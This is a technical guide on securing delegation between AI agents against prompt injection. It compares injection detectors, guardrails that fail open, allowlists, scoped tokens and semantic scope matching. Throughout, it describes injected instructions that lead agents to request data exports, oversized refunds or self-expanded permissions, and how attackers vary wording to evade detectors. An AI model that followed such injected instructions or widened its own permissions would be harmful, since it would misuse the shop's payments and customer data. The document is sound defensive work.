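A detector of this kind gives each case a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Results therefore mean little unless they include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. OpenAI has published two sets of results for its injection detector, one on its former documentation site and a later one on its current site. Both include the share of bad tool calls that the detector caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of legitimate cases.

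| Model that judges the call | Caught, earlier results | Caught, later results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 98.6% | 0% |

The models have the same names in both sets, so the drop probably comes from different test cases or a change to the detector.

The zeros mean that these models could not catch bad calls at any threshold that kept false alarms to 1%. But at a looser threshold in the later test, the default model caught at least 95% of the bad calls, and 99.86% of its alarms were correct.

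That last figure depends on the mix of cases in the test. The detector raised about 14 false alarms for every 10,000 correct ones, and it flagged more than 1% of the legitimate cases. The test must therefore have had fewer than 1,400 legitimate cases for every 10,000 bad calls that the detector caught. In a real shop, almost all calls are legitimate. If 10 calls in 10,000 are bad, the same detector would stop around ten bad calls and at least 100 legitimate ones. If ten out of eleven alarms are false, staff may soon start approving everything.

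Open-source detectors have a similar problem. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested several on emails containing injected instructions from BIPIA, a public benchmark. Deepset's detector caught all of them, but 36% of its alarms were false. PIGuard caught roughly 94%, judging by its scores, and 21% of its alarms were false. The harmless examples came from a different dataset, WildGuardMix, rather than from BIPIA's emails, so the results are little evidence of how often either detector would block an ordinary complaint about a damaged parcel.

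*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) criticizes how developers of such detectors usually report results. Many choose a new threshold for each test set, but a shop has to set its threshold before the messages arrive. Many also don't disclose the threshold they used. Goehausen and Sousa evaluated a detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. In a second pass, they kept near-duplicates together so that the detector couldn't score well by having trained on a slightly different version of a test prompt. They work for the company behind the detector, so they had an interest in the outcome, but both criticisms apply to any vendor's figures, including their own.

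None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts. OpenAI and Mozilla.ai used fixed sets of cases, whereas a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. If a detector misses 5% of injected messages and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from failures should do better. Changing the wording helped in Lupinacci and colleagues' malware tests, where no model resisted all six prompts. Repeated attempts do trigger alarms, which helps if someone is monitoring them.

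### When the check itself breaks

A guardrail that depends on a second model can fail if the model's provider has an outage or the developer misspells the model's name. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library then reports `tripwire_triggered=False`, as if the check had found nothing, and lets the request through. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", but security engineers would usually say it fails open. With a misspelled model name, the check would pass every message, and the developer might not notice for months.

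A developer can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to make the library raise an exception instead. OpenAI documented the permissive default in both November 2025 and February 2026, and the TypeScript version of the library has the same default. For security-testing agents, however, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. NVIDIA's guardrails library lets the developer choose whether to fail open or closed when there is an error in its connection to a scanning service from the company F5.

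Failing closed means that an outage at the model's provider stops every refund. A shop can limit the disruption by sending those refunds to a person, and by failing open only for agents that can't do much harm, such as one that answers questions about opening hours.

The developer's own code can fail open even if the library doesn't. In OpenAI's homework example for TypeScript, the guardrail trips only if the second model's answer is exactly "true". If the model returns no answer, the comparison is false and the message passes. Another version of the example, in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, mistakenly trips when the message is not about homework, so it would block ordinary customers and let the homework through. The rest of that sample sends a homework question and prints a warning if the guardrail doesn't trip, so anyone who runs it should notice the mistake. Developers should test every guardrail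 with a message it ought to block, a message it ought to pass, and a deliberate failure of the second model.

### Putting the guardrail on the delegated message

Checking every call to a model covers more than the first message. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from AWS, inspects each prompt before the model reads it and each response afterwards. An administrator can make these checks mandatory for a whole account, so the billing agent's model can't read the support agent's message without a check, whichever agent came first. The developer can mark which parts of the prompt to check, so that the guardrail skips trusted text such as the agent's instructions. A message from another agent shouldn't count as trusted text, because it may repeat something from a stranger's email. Tool calls to outside systems need a separate check, since this guardrail covers only what goes into and comes out of the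 model.

In OpenAI's SDK, the developer can make the delegation itself a function tool. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of the Python documentation on tools, shows how to start an agent from inside an ordinary function. Because the SDK treats this as a function tool, it can have a tool guardrail, which a handoff or `as_tool()` can't:

```
@function_tool(tool_input_guardrails=[check_request])
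async def ask_billing(task: str, order: int, amount: float) -> str:
    message = f"{task}: order {order}, {amount} dollars"
    result = await Runner.run(billing_agent, input=message)
    return str(result.final_output)
```

The support agent's model has to fill in three fields instead of writing a free-form message. `check_request` runs every time before the billing agent starts, and can apply the same comparisons as the refund check in ADK. It should accept only known values for `task`, since that field could otherwise hold a paragraph of injected text.

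For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which here is the payment function. The payment function needs its own guardrail because another agent may reach the billing agent by a different route. The `check_request` guardrail on `ask_billing` stops a bad request earlier, before the billing agent's model reads it. It covers only that function, so the developer also has to remove any handoff from the support agent to the billing agent. Otherwise the support agent's model can choose the handoff, and `check_request` won't run.

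## How is an allowlist of task scopes written and enforced?

The guardrail accepts only known values for the `task` field in `ask_billing`. These values form an allowlist, so any task not on it is forbidden. A list of forbidden tasks would be weaker, because the shop's developers can list the few tasks the support agent should request but can't predict every task an injected instruction might contain.

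### Which agents may ask, and for what

An allowlist for delegation has two parts. A contact list records which agents may delegate to which, and a task list records what each may ask for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates these decisions, so permission to contact an agent doesn't authorize the requests that follow.

A contact list could have stopped AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow, where agents in the same channel joined one team by default. If the list had no entry linking the sorting agent to the stronger record-management agent, the planted instruction could not have brought the record-management agent in. But a contact list doesn't help when the support agent asks the billing agent to export the customer list, because the support agent has good reasons to contact the billing agent, so the contact list has to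 allow it.

In principle, a task list could also control which agents may make contact, since an agent with no entries can't ask for anything. A separate contact list is still useful because software can apply it before the receiving agent's model reads any of the message, including any injected instruction.

### What a usable scope contains

Each entry in the allowlist is a scope, a machine-readable statement of what may be done, to which resources and within which limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization envelope" for a scope that limits a task's operations, objects, recipients, time window and delegation depth. The scope for a refund must also limit the arguments and the number of uses.

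| Field | What it limits | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation | The support agent asks for an export instead of a refund |
| Resource | The order, account or file | The refund is for another customer's order |
| Argument limits | Values such as the amount | The refund is for 900 dollars instead of 40 |
| Recipient | Who gets the money or data | The money goes to an attacker's card |
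| Expiry | How long the permission lasts | A request succeeds weeks after the ticket closed |
| Number of uses | How often the agent may use it | The same refund goes out twice |
| Delegation depth | How many more times agents may pass the task on | The billing agent gives the refund to an outside agent |

Most of these fields already exist in a protocol for purchases through AI agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines an "allowance" with six required fields: a one-time marker, a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. A payment provider turns the customer's card details into a token with these limits. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token works only once.

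The protocol counts money in cents, so a limit of 100 dollars is written as 10000. A developer who writes 100 sets a limit of one dollar, a mistake someone will notice quickly. Writing 10000 in a system that counts in dollars is worse, because it permits payments up to a hundred times the intended limit. The scope's definition should therefore include the unit.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task scoping, which limits the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. The paper recommends resource scoping as the foundation. A company can list its databases and folders and use ordinary software to block access to them, but a task such as drafting a financial report is hard to express as a fixed set of operations. Resource limits still apply even if an attacker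 tricks the model.

Resource scoping alone is too loose for the billing agent. The agent needs access to the payment system to refund 40 dollars, and the same access lets it refund 900. Task scoping is also easier here than in South and colleagues' example, because the support agent sends a request with fixed fields instead of an open-ended assignment.

### The refund allowlist

Let *T* be the set of operations that a task requires, *C* the set that the caller may request, and *B* the set that the receiving agent may carry out. The task may go ahead only if

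*T* ⊆ *C* ∩ *B*

A task is allowed only if the caller may request every operation it needs and the receiver may carry out each one. An operation includes its arguments, so "refund 40 dollars on order 1182" and "refund 900 dollars on order 1182" are different operations. A single step that breaks this rule is enough to refuse the whole task, ideally before the agent has carried out any other steps.

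*C* contains what the support agent may request, which differs from what it can do itself. The support agent has no access to payments but may still ask for a refund. *C* also has to stay within the employee's own authority, or the billing agent becomes a confused deputy. Here is the shop's allowlist for refunds of up to 100 dollars to the ticket's own customer:

```
contacts:
    support_agent -> billing_agent

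tasks:
  - caller:            support_agent
    receiver:          billing_agent
    action:            refund
    resource:          an order placed by ticket.customer
    amount:            more than 0 and at most 100
    currency:          USD
    recipient:         the card or account that paid for the order
    expires:           when the ticket closes
    uses:              1 per ticket
    delegation_depth:  0

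anything else:         refuse
```

The help-desk software sets `ticket.customer` from the ticket the employee has open, so the model can't choose the customer. A delegation depth of 0 means that the billing agent has to issue the refund itself. The legitimate request for 40 dollars on order 1182 passes as follows:

1. The contact list has an entry from the support agent to the billing agent.
2. The requested action is a refund, which is on the task list.
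3. The shop's database shows that the ticket's customer placed order 1182.
4. The amount is above 0 and no more than 100 dollars.
5. The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
6. The ticket is still open, and nobody has issued a refund on it.
7. The billing agent has permission to issue refunds, and does so without involving another agent.

The request to export the customer list fails at step 2. The billing agent can export the list, so the operation is in *B*, but the support agent has no entry for it, so it isn't in *C*. The request for 900 dollars fails at step 4 because the amount exceeds the limit.

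A supervisor might still want to allow the $900 refund. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates authority under stated conditions, from an approval, in which a person permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. After an approval, the software should create an entry for one $900 refund on order 1182. Raising the general limit to $900 would also permit refunds the supervisor has never reviewed.

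The allowlist doesn't stop every wrong refund below the limit. If the employee asks for a refund of 40 dollars and the support agent requests 95, the request passes. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit of 500 dollars. If the user tells the agent to pay 100 dollars, the limit doesn't entitle it to pay 499. The paper treats the standing limit and the authorization of a particular task as separate controls, and a system can use both.

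In the shop, the employee could enter the order and amount in a form, and the help-desk software could write a temporary entry for exactly 40 dollars on order 1182. This reduces *C* to a single operation. If the employee instead types a sentence to the support agent, the software first has to derive the order and amount from it.

### Why ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse

OAuth is the usual way to let a program act on a person's account with another service without learning the password. The person approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the program receives an access token that it sends with its requests. Google finds that the available scopes are often broader than an agent needs, so it recommends further limits on agents that use OAuth.

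Sharma and colleagues trace this to the difference between operators and operands. In "transfer 100 dollars to Bob", the operator is "transfer" and the operands are the amount and the recipient. An ordinary OAuth scope covers only the operator, so when a bank asks the user whether the agent may make transfers, the user's approval doesn't cover the amount or the recipient. In their tests, every malicious call that kept the permitted operator and changed the operands passed a check of the operator alone. Such a check would also allow the 900-dollar refund.

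*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth with a field for more detailed, structured authorization, in which a request can specify an action, a location, an amount and the account to be paid. The server must refuse a request with unknown fields or missing required ones. Otherwise, a misspelled name for the amount limit might leave the payment without a limit.

An allowlist entry that lists several actions and several resources permits every combination of them. Suppose the shop writes an entry with the actions "read" and "refund" and the resources "this customer's orders" and "all invoices". The support agent can then request refunds on all invoices, when the developer probably only meant it to read them. Writing two separate entries avoids this.

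The subset test also needs a definition of "narrower" for each field. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not others, so software that compares only the words can get the answer wrong. For refunds, the definition is simple because a lower amount or an earlier expiry is narrower.

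Sharma and colleagues doubt that finer scopes are enough. A scope such as `transfer_up_to_500` doesn't specify the recipient, and adding a scope for each combination of amount and recipient soon produces too many scopes. Some values, such as a quarter of the balance in another account, also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. They also think asking the user to confirm each call is no better, because people turn on automatic approval.

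This objection is strong against fixed scopes that a user approves in advance, but weaker against rules that software evaluates when the call arrives. One rule can check any amount against the 100-dollar limit and any customer against the customer on the ticket, so the shop doesn't need a separate scope for every combination. The rule still permits too much within its limits, as with the 95-dollar refund.

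### Enforcing the list at a gateway or inside a tool

AWS can enforce such rules at a gateway, a server that receives an agent's tool calls before the tools do. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example similar to the shop's allowlist. The rule is written in Cedar, a language for access rules, and lets a named user call a refund tool if the amount is below 500 dollars. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, the gateway allows a request only if a rule permits it and none forbids it, so a gateway with no rules refuses everything.

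The example has no condition on the order or the customer. According to an AWS description of the rule format, a rule can use only the tool's input values, so it can't look up the open ticket. The shop could add the ticket's customer to the inputs, as long as its own code, not the model, fills in that value. Alternatively, the refund tool can look up the ticket itself.

AWS also has rules that depend on earlier calls in the session. In one example, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the last hour. This prevents a transfer to an account number the model made up. It may not stop an injected instruction to look up an account and then pay it, unless the lookup tool only works for accounts the user has approved.

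The check can also run inside the tool. Google's example in ADK is a database tool with an allowlist of tables. The model writes the query, while the developer's code supplies the policy through the tool's context. In outline, the tool does this:

```
query(text, tool_context):
    policy = tool_context.policy        # set by the developer
    used   = tables_in(text)

    if used is not a subset of policy.tables:
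        refuse
    if policy.select_only and text does not begin with "SELECT":
        refuse
    run text
```

The table check requires every table in a query to be on the policy's list. If the list contains `orders` and `refunds`, a query that combines `orders` with `customers` fails. The last check is supposed to make the tool read-only, since `SELECT` is the database command for reading data.

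That check is weak. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes a flaw in ExecuteAutomation's database server for agents, which relied on the same check. With PostgreSQL, a query could begin with `SELECT`, end that command with a semicolon and add a second command that changes data. A single `SELECT` can also call a function that changes something. In the published demonstration, one such query shut down another that was still running. The advisory rates the severity as high, at 8.1.

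Google's table check may catch a second command if the function that lists the tables reads the whole text. Google leaves that function to the developer. A query that only calls a database function may not name any tables. Its set of tables is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of every allowlist, so the query passes both checks.

The advisory recommends blocking chained queries and setting detailed permissions in the database itself. If the tool logs in with an account that can only read the listed tables and run approved functions, the database rejects everything else, however the query begins.

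Google's Java, Go and Python versions of the example also enforce the policy differently. The Java version has the read-only condition backwards, so it skips the `SELECT` check when the read-only setting is on. The Go version skips the table check if the policy has no valid list of tables, while the Python version treats a missing list as empty and rejects any query that uses a table.

The best place for a check depends on the information it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent can bypass it more easily than a check close to the resource. The latter may have access only to the caller's credential. This is another reason to keep both `check_request` and the guardrail on the payment function.

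Security testing offers a useful comparison, because the scope exists in writing before the work begins. A company that hires testers to attack its systems agrees with them on the targets and dates. The advice from OpenAI on reviewers and failing closed belongs to a five-step checklist for enforcing such a document when an agent does the testing:

1. Compare the proposed target, action, arguments, caller and time with the approved scope.
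2. Have a separate policy program or reviewer judge the exact action.
3. Refuse targets outside the scope, as well as actions such as stealing credentials, making destructive changes or trying to bypass the policy.
4. Pause for a person's approval if the action is ambiguous or risky.
5. Set independent limits on files, networks, identities and projects, keep a record of decisions and results, and fail closed.

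OpenAI combines an allowlist with a list of forbidden actions, which is useful because a destructive command can target a machine that is within scope. The shop might similarly forbid any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, so that a carelessly written new allowlist entry can't permit it.

### Handoffs that narrow the receiving agent's tools

Some frameworks apply an allowlist by limiting the tools available to the receiving agent. In PraisonAI, a handoff uses "intersect" mode by default, so the receiving agent gets only the tools that both agents have. In "passthrough" mode, the former default, the receiving agent keeps all its own tools. The developer can block specific tools in either mode.

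Intersect mode prevents an agent from gaining permissions through a handoff. If a reception agent can only search documents, it can't get code executed by handing off to an agent that can both search documents and execute code. But this rule fails in the shop because it stops the billing agent from issuing the refund. The support agent can read orders and write emails, while the billing agent can read orders, issue refunds and export customer data, so the only tool they share is the one that reads orders.

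In such cases, PraisonAI advises giving the missing tool to the delegating agent instead of switching modes. In the shop, that would give the agent that reads strangers' emails access to payments, which defeats the purpose of having two agents. Intersect mode suits agents that share the same authority and divide up the work, but not delegation to a specialist for its extra authority.

The subset test avoids the problem because *C* contains what the support agent may request rather than the tools it has. The shop could use passthrough mode, block the export tool and check every refund against the task list at the payment function. However, the shop would have to keep its list of blocked tools up to date, because any tool a developer later adds to the billing agent is available after a handoff until someone blocks it.

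Developers should also test what the default does. In PraisonAI's own example, the agent that hands off the task has no tools, so under the documented rule the receiving agent should get none. But according to a comment in the code, the receiving agent gets the search tool.

### Testing the same requests with and without scopes

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what protection a scope adds when a model has already followed an injected instruction. Hagverdiyev used paired replay, which submits the same request under every condition. In an ordinary test, the model runs again for each type of protection and may write a different request each time, which makes it hard to tell whether the protection worked or the model happened to behave better.

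The experiment had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, a model received a task, fetched content containing a malicious instruction and wrote its next request. The software saved the request, restored the test system to its earlier state and submitted the request under four conditions. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each went through every scenario ten times and together produced 6,374 valid decisions. In 2,054 of them, the model requested something outside its task.

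| Condition | What the service checked | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | Whether the token was valid, but not the action or resource | 1,649 |
| Scoped token | Also whether the token covered the action and resource | 0 |
| Key-bound token | The same scope, and whether the caller had the matching private key | 0 |
| External policy engine | The same scope, with a separate program making the decision | 0 |

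With the broad token, the share of decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining 405 out-of-scope requests failed for reasons other than the scopes. The three scoped conditions also allowed all 2,463 in-scope tool requests.

A correctly programmed check should produce these zeros. Each scenario came with a list of permitted actions and resources, each attack involved something outside that list, and the service checked requests against it. The experiment therefore confirms that a scope can contain a model that has followed a malicious instruction, but it doesn't measure how well people write scopes for real work.

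The main experiment also doesn't rule out benefits from key-bound tokens or external policy engines. Nobody stole a token, so the experiment didn't test the protection that a private key provides. The policy engine took a median of 14 to 24 milliseconds per request, compared with about 2 for ordinary tokens, but this delay is short compared with the seconds a model may need to write a call.

The results on completed work are less clear. After a refusal, each model could make one more decision. Hagverdiyev counted it as a safe continuation if the model made a permitted request that succeeded or stopped using tools. With the scoped token, the share of safe continuations ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. Because stopping tool use counted as safe, these figures don't show how often the models completed the task.

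A smaller test did measure task completion, using six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. With injected instructions, Llama 3.2 3B completed 5 of 24 runs with broad permissions and 6 of 24 with scoped ones. The benchmark recorded 11 successful attacks with broad permissions and none with scoped ones. Without injected instructions, the model completed 9 of 24 runs in both conditions. The scopes didn't noticeably reduce the number of completed runs, but this is weak evidence because the model failed most runs even with broad permissions.

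The experiment covers attacks like the export of the customer list, because the export requires a different action from the permitted one. The 900-dollar refund uses the permitted action on the permitted order, so a scope that contains only those two fields would allow it. In an earlier pilot, Hagverdiyev also saw an agent make a legitimate payment twice under a fixed scope, because the scope did not limit the number of uses.

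### Who writes the list and keeps it current

In the shop, the finance department should decide what the billing agent may do, and the head of support should decide what support staff may request, but neither is likely to write access rules in code. South and colleagues suggest that a person describe the limits in plain language and a model turn them into structured rules, which the person then corrects and approves. AWS offers a tool of this kind that can convert a sentence about refunds into the policy language Cedar.

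The reviewer needs to test the rules as well as read them. AWS's refund example is supposed to allow refunds of 500 dollars or less, but its rule requires the amount to be below 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The rule also has no lower limit, so a negative amount would pass unless the refund tool rejects it. For the shop's list, the reviewer should try refunds of 0, 100, 100.01 and −40 dollars, and a refund on another customer's order.

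A correct allowlist can become outdated without anyone editing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes tool-set drift, in which an agent gains new tools after its approval or a provider changes what a tool does. If the payment company changes its refund function so it can also send money to a new card, the entry "refund" permits more than the finance department agreed to. The survey recommends a new review whenever tools or their input formats change.

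A permission can also remain in place after the reason for it has gone. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that sends a queued message after someone has withdrawn the approval. The billing agent's software should therefore check the allowlist again just before the agent pays, as the refund check in ADK does after a pause.

If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the billing agent may try again and pay the customer twice. If the software counts an attempt as a use before it knows the result, it could block the retry of a refund that never went out. The Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a caller attach the same key to each retry so that the server doesn't create a second payment token. A refund function could use the same method.

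A strict list also blocks legitimate work. An employee might need to refund two damaged parcels on one ticket, or send a refund to a new card because the bank cancelled the old one. The shop's allowlist blocks both the second refund and the new card. Hagverdiyev's experiment doesn't measure this problem, because the prepared scopes already covered its permitted requests.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between giving agents too much authority and interrupting their work. It cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Such an agent may get a refusal even though a permitted tool would do the job. If the refusal names the permitted option, such as a refund of up to 100 dollars, a person may not need to step in.

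Staff who handle frequent exceptions can tire of them, as they do of false alarms, or may be tempted to grant permanent permission. The shop should therefore count the refusals that a supervisor later overrules. If most of them involve a second parcel, the head of support can change the limit from one refund per ticket to one per order without changing the other fields.

The agents themselves must not be able to make such changes, because an injected instruction could then lead an agent to add a forbidden task to the allowlist. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the model could neither write nor expand its own permissions. The shop should store the list where none of its agents' tools can write, including tools that edit files or run commands. It should also protect the ticket records, because a support agent that can change the customer on a ticket can make another customer's order eligible for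 a refund without changing the list.

Some systems do let a model adjust permissions while it works. Progent, which Hagverdiyev discusses, checks whether each proposed change narrows or widens the agent's authority, and requires approval for any change that widens it. Under this rule, the support agent could lower its own limit from $100 to $40 for the current task, but would need a person's permission to raise it again.

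## Can a request in plain language be checked against an allowlist?

An allowlist check compares names and numbers, which `ask_billing` supplies in separate fields. But agents usually delegate in sentences. The support agent might write, "Please sort out the damaged parcel on order 1182, the customer should get 40 dollars back." The list has no entry for "sort out", and the billing agent could reasonably respond with a refund, a voucher or a discount on the next order.

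*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as a gap between a goal and a set of limits that software can enforce. Something still has to work out which operations a plain-language request permits, and a better token format doesn't do that.

### The missing field in A2A messages

This problem arises in A2A, the protocol the support agent would use if the billing agent ran on another company's servers. In version 1 of the protocol, messages have no field for the operation the sender wants. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists eight message fields: the message's ID, its task, its conversation, the direction it travels in, its content, any extensions, extra metadata and references to other tasks.

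In A2A, an agent describes itself in a file called an Agent Card, which lists each of its skills with an ID and, optionally, security requirements specific to that skill. The billing agent's card could state that the skill `issue-refund` requires a particular OAuth scope. But the skill's ID appears only on the card, so the billing agent has to infer from the text of each message which skill the sender means, and therefore which requirement applies.

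AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that builds open infrastructure for agents, bases its access rules on tool names. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains that a rule can apply to a tool call over MCP because the request includes the tool's name, but that a message from one agent to another over A2A has no tool name to check.

An injected request for the customer list therefore reaches the billing agent's model before any such rule can apply. A rule on the export tool can still stop the export, but by then the model may have carried out other parts of the request.

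### Declaring the operation

In August 2026, AGNTCY proposed that the caller declare the operation in the message's metadata, using A2A's mechanism for extensions. For the refund, the relevant parts of the message would look like this:

```
parts:
    text: "Please refund 40 dollars on order 1182."
metadata:
    declared-operation:
        skillId:    issue-refund
        actions:    [refund]
        resources:  [order:1182]
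```

The billing agent's server can check the declaration before its model reads the text. The format is only an illustration. When AGNTCY published it, nobody had registered such an extension.

The proposal depends on one rule: a declaration may narrow what the caller is already permitted to request, but never widen it. Let *D* be the set of declared operations. In the subset test for the refund allowlist, *T* was what the task requires, *C* what the caller may request and *B* what the receiving agent may carry out. With a declaration, the test becomes

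*T* ⊆ *C* ∩ *B* ∩ *D*

Now suppose a developer treats declaring an operation as permission to request it. The test is then *T* ⊆ (*C* ∪ *D*) ∩ *B*. An injected instruction makes the support agent declare "export customer list". The export is in *D* because the support agent declared it, and in *B* because the billing agent can do it, so the request passes. Under the narrowing rule it fails, because the export isn't in *C*.

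A declaration can also be false. For example, the metadata might declare a refund when the text is a request for the customer list. AGNTCY therefore requires the receiving agent to keep checking the work it actually performs. If the work goes beyond the declaration, the agent should refuse it or move the task to the A2A state that pauses it for authorization. A2A's specification doesn't define what a permission obtained in that state covers or how long it lasts, so the shop would have to define both.

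AGNTCY's example has no field for an amount, so a 900-dollar refund on order 1182 would carry the same declaration as the genuine refund, though a developer could add the field. An agent that doesn't support the extension ignores the declaration and behaves as before, and a caller might leave the declaration out. The billing agent's card can mark the extension as required, which obliges callers to comply with it, but the billing agent's server should also reject any message without a declaration.

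### Matching a task to scopes before issuing a token

A declaration still leaves open whether the operation fits what the person asked for. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, gave that question to a language model at the authorization server, the program that issues access tokens. In ordinary OAuth, the agent asks this server for scopes by name, and the server never receives the user's request. El Helou and colleagues, who work at Cisco, add a trusted proxy that supplies it:

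1. The proxy receives the user's request, stores it under an ID and passes both to the agent.
2. The agent decides which tools it needs and asks for access to them through the proxy, quoting the ID.
3. The proxy attaches the original request, so the agent can't substitute its own version.
4. A matcher at the authorization server compares the request with each tool the agent asked for.
5. The server issues a token limited to the tools that match.

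They tested two matchers. In the similarity matcher, a model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. The software converts this description and those of all available tools into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It approves the requested tool if that tool is the closest match and the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the reasoning matcher, a model is given the user's request and the tool's name and description, and judges whether the tool is appropriate.

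The test tasks came from *ASTRA*, a dataset that Outshift by Cisco says draws on 12 real MCP servers with 10 to 90 tools each. A model wrote tasks that needed one to three tools but didn't name them, and the researchers paired the tasks with right and wrong tools. In the results below, precision is the share of approved tools that were right, and recall is the share of right tools that the matcher approved.

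| Matcher | Tools per task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The reasoning matcher worked well on tasks that needed one tool and poorly on those that needed three. An agent usually needs all its tools to finish, so each additional tool adds another chance for a refusal to stall the task. If the matcher approves each of three necessary tools independently with a probability of 0.57, it will refuse at least one of them in about 81% of tasks (1 − 0.57³). The measured false negative rate for three-tool tasks reached 78%.

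Wrong approvals also became more common. With three tools per task, about one approval in five was for a tool the task didn't need, and the agent would have held a token for it. The researchers picked the wrong tools at random, mostly from the same server as the right one, and left attacker-designed requests for future work. They used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better.

The wording of the task mattered too. On three-tool tasks from another dataset, Toucan, recall was 0.86, compared with 0.57. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to Toucan's tasks, which often read like a list of steps, each clearly matching one tool.

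An injected instruction in a customer's email can't easily reach this matcher, because the proxy captures the employee's request before the support agent reads any email. If the proxy in front of the billing agent captures only the support agent's message, delegation weakens that protection, as it does for OpenAI's injection detector. El Helou and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of agents needs a way to preserve the original requester's context, and they haven't built one. The matcher also reads tool descriptions, so the company has to trust whoever writes them.

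Even a perfect matcher of this kind would allow the 900-dollar refund, because the refund tool is the right tool for a refund and the matcher receives the tool's name and description but not the arguments.

Later systems have developed the idea. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS combines semantic matching with tokens whose permissions can only shrink. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the delegating agent to choose the scopes. In its case study, an agent checks a reported boundary change with help from three specialists, one each for satellite images, survey data and legal documents. The trained model gave each specialist fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. The shop would still need a fixed upper limit, in case the delegating agent has read an injected instruction.

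### Turning the user's words into a rule

Sharma and colleagues also start from the user's sentence, but they use a model only once, to translate it. Ordinary software does the rest, and it checks arguments as well as tool names. Their system, PAuth, works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task. Every server involved receives it, along with descriptions of all the available tools.
2. A model on each server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call tools, do arithmetic and test conditions, but nothing ever runs it.
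3. Software extracts from the program a "slice" for each of the server's own tools. A slice contains the expected call, the calculations behind its arguments and the conditions that must hold.
4. The software compiles the slices into rules.
5. When a call arrives, the server works out what each argument should be and compares it with the argument it received. If any argument differs, the server asks the user about that specific call.

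An argument may depend on data from another server. In one example, the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Citi returns the balance, 1,200 dollars, in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced it. Chase verifies the signature, divides the balance by four and accepts only a payment of 300 dollars to Citi. The agent carries the envelope between the servers but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

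The refund on order 1182 could go through the same process. Suppose the employee types, "Refund 40 dollars on order 1182 to the card that paid for it." The payment service's slice would look roughly like this:

```
let order = orders.get(1182)
payments.refund(order = 1182, card = order.card, amount = 40)
```

The support agent looks up the order, and the order system returns the card in a signed envelope. The support agent then delegates the refund in free-form language. When the billing agent calls the payment service, the service takes the card from the envelope and checks all three arguments. The genuine refund matches, but refunds of 900 dollars and 95 dollars don't, even though the shop's allowlist would have permitted the 95-dollar one. The request to export the customer list matches no rule.

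The allowlist is still necessary because PAuth would prompt the employee to confirm the 900-dollar refund, which this employee has no authority to approve. A PAuth rule also has no field for counting uses, so the payment service needs its own protection against issuing the same 40-dollar refund twice.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues wrote 634 malicious calls for 100 tasks, most of them adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. The calls changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and let 71 of the 100 tasks run without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out details or depended on information that wasn't available to the server in advance, as in "read this file and follow the instructions". After the researchers rewrote those tasks to include the missing details, all 100 ran without interruption. The translation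 cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, and each server involved incurs that cost.

Only the translation relies on a model's judgement. If the model writes code outside the permitted grammar, the server lets it try twice more and authorizes nothing if both attempts fail. If the code is valid but wrong, legitimate calls usually don't match it and the user has to approve them. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error is very unlikely to permit a harmful call, because the wrong rule would have to match that call's exact arguments.

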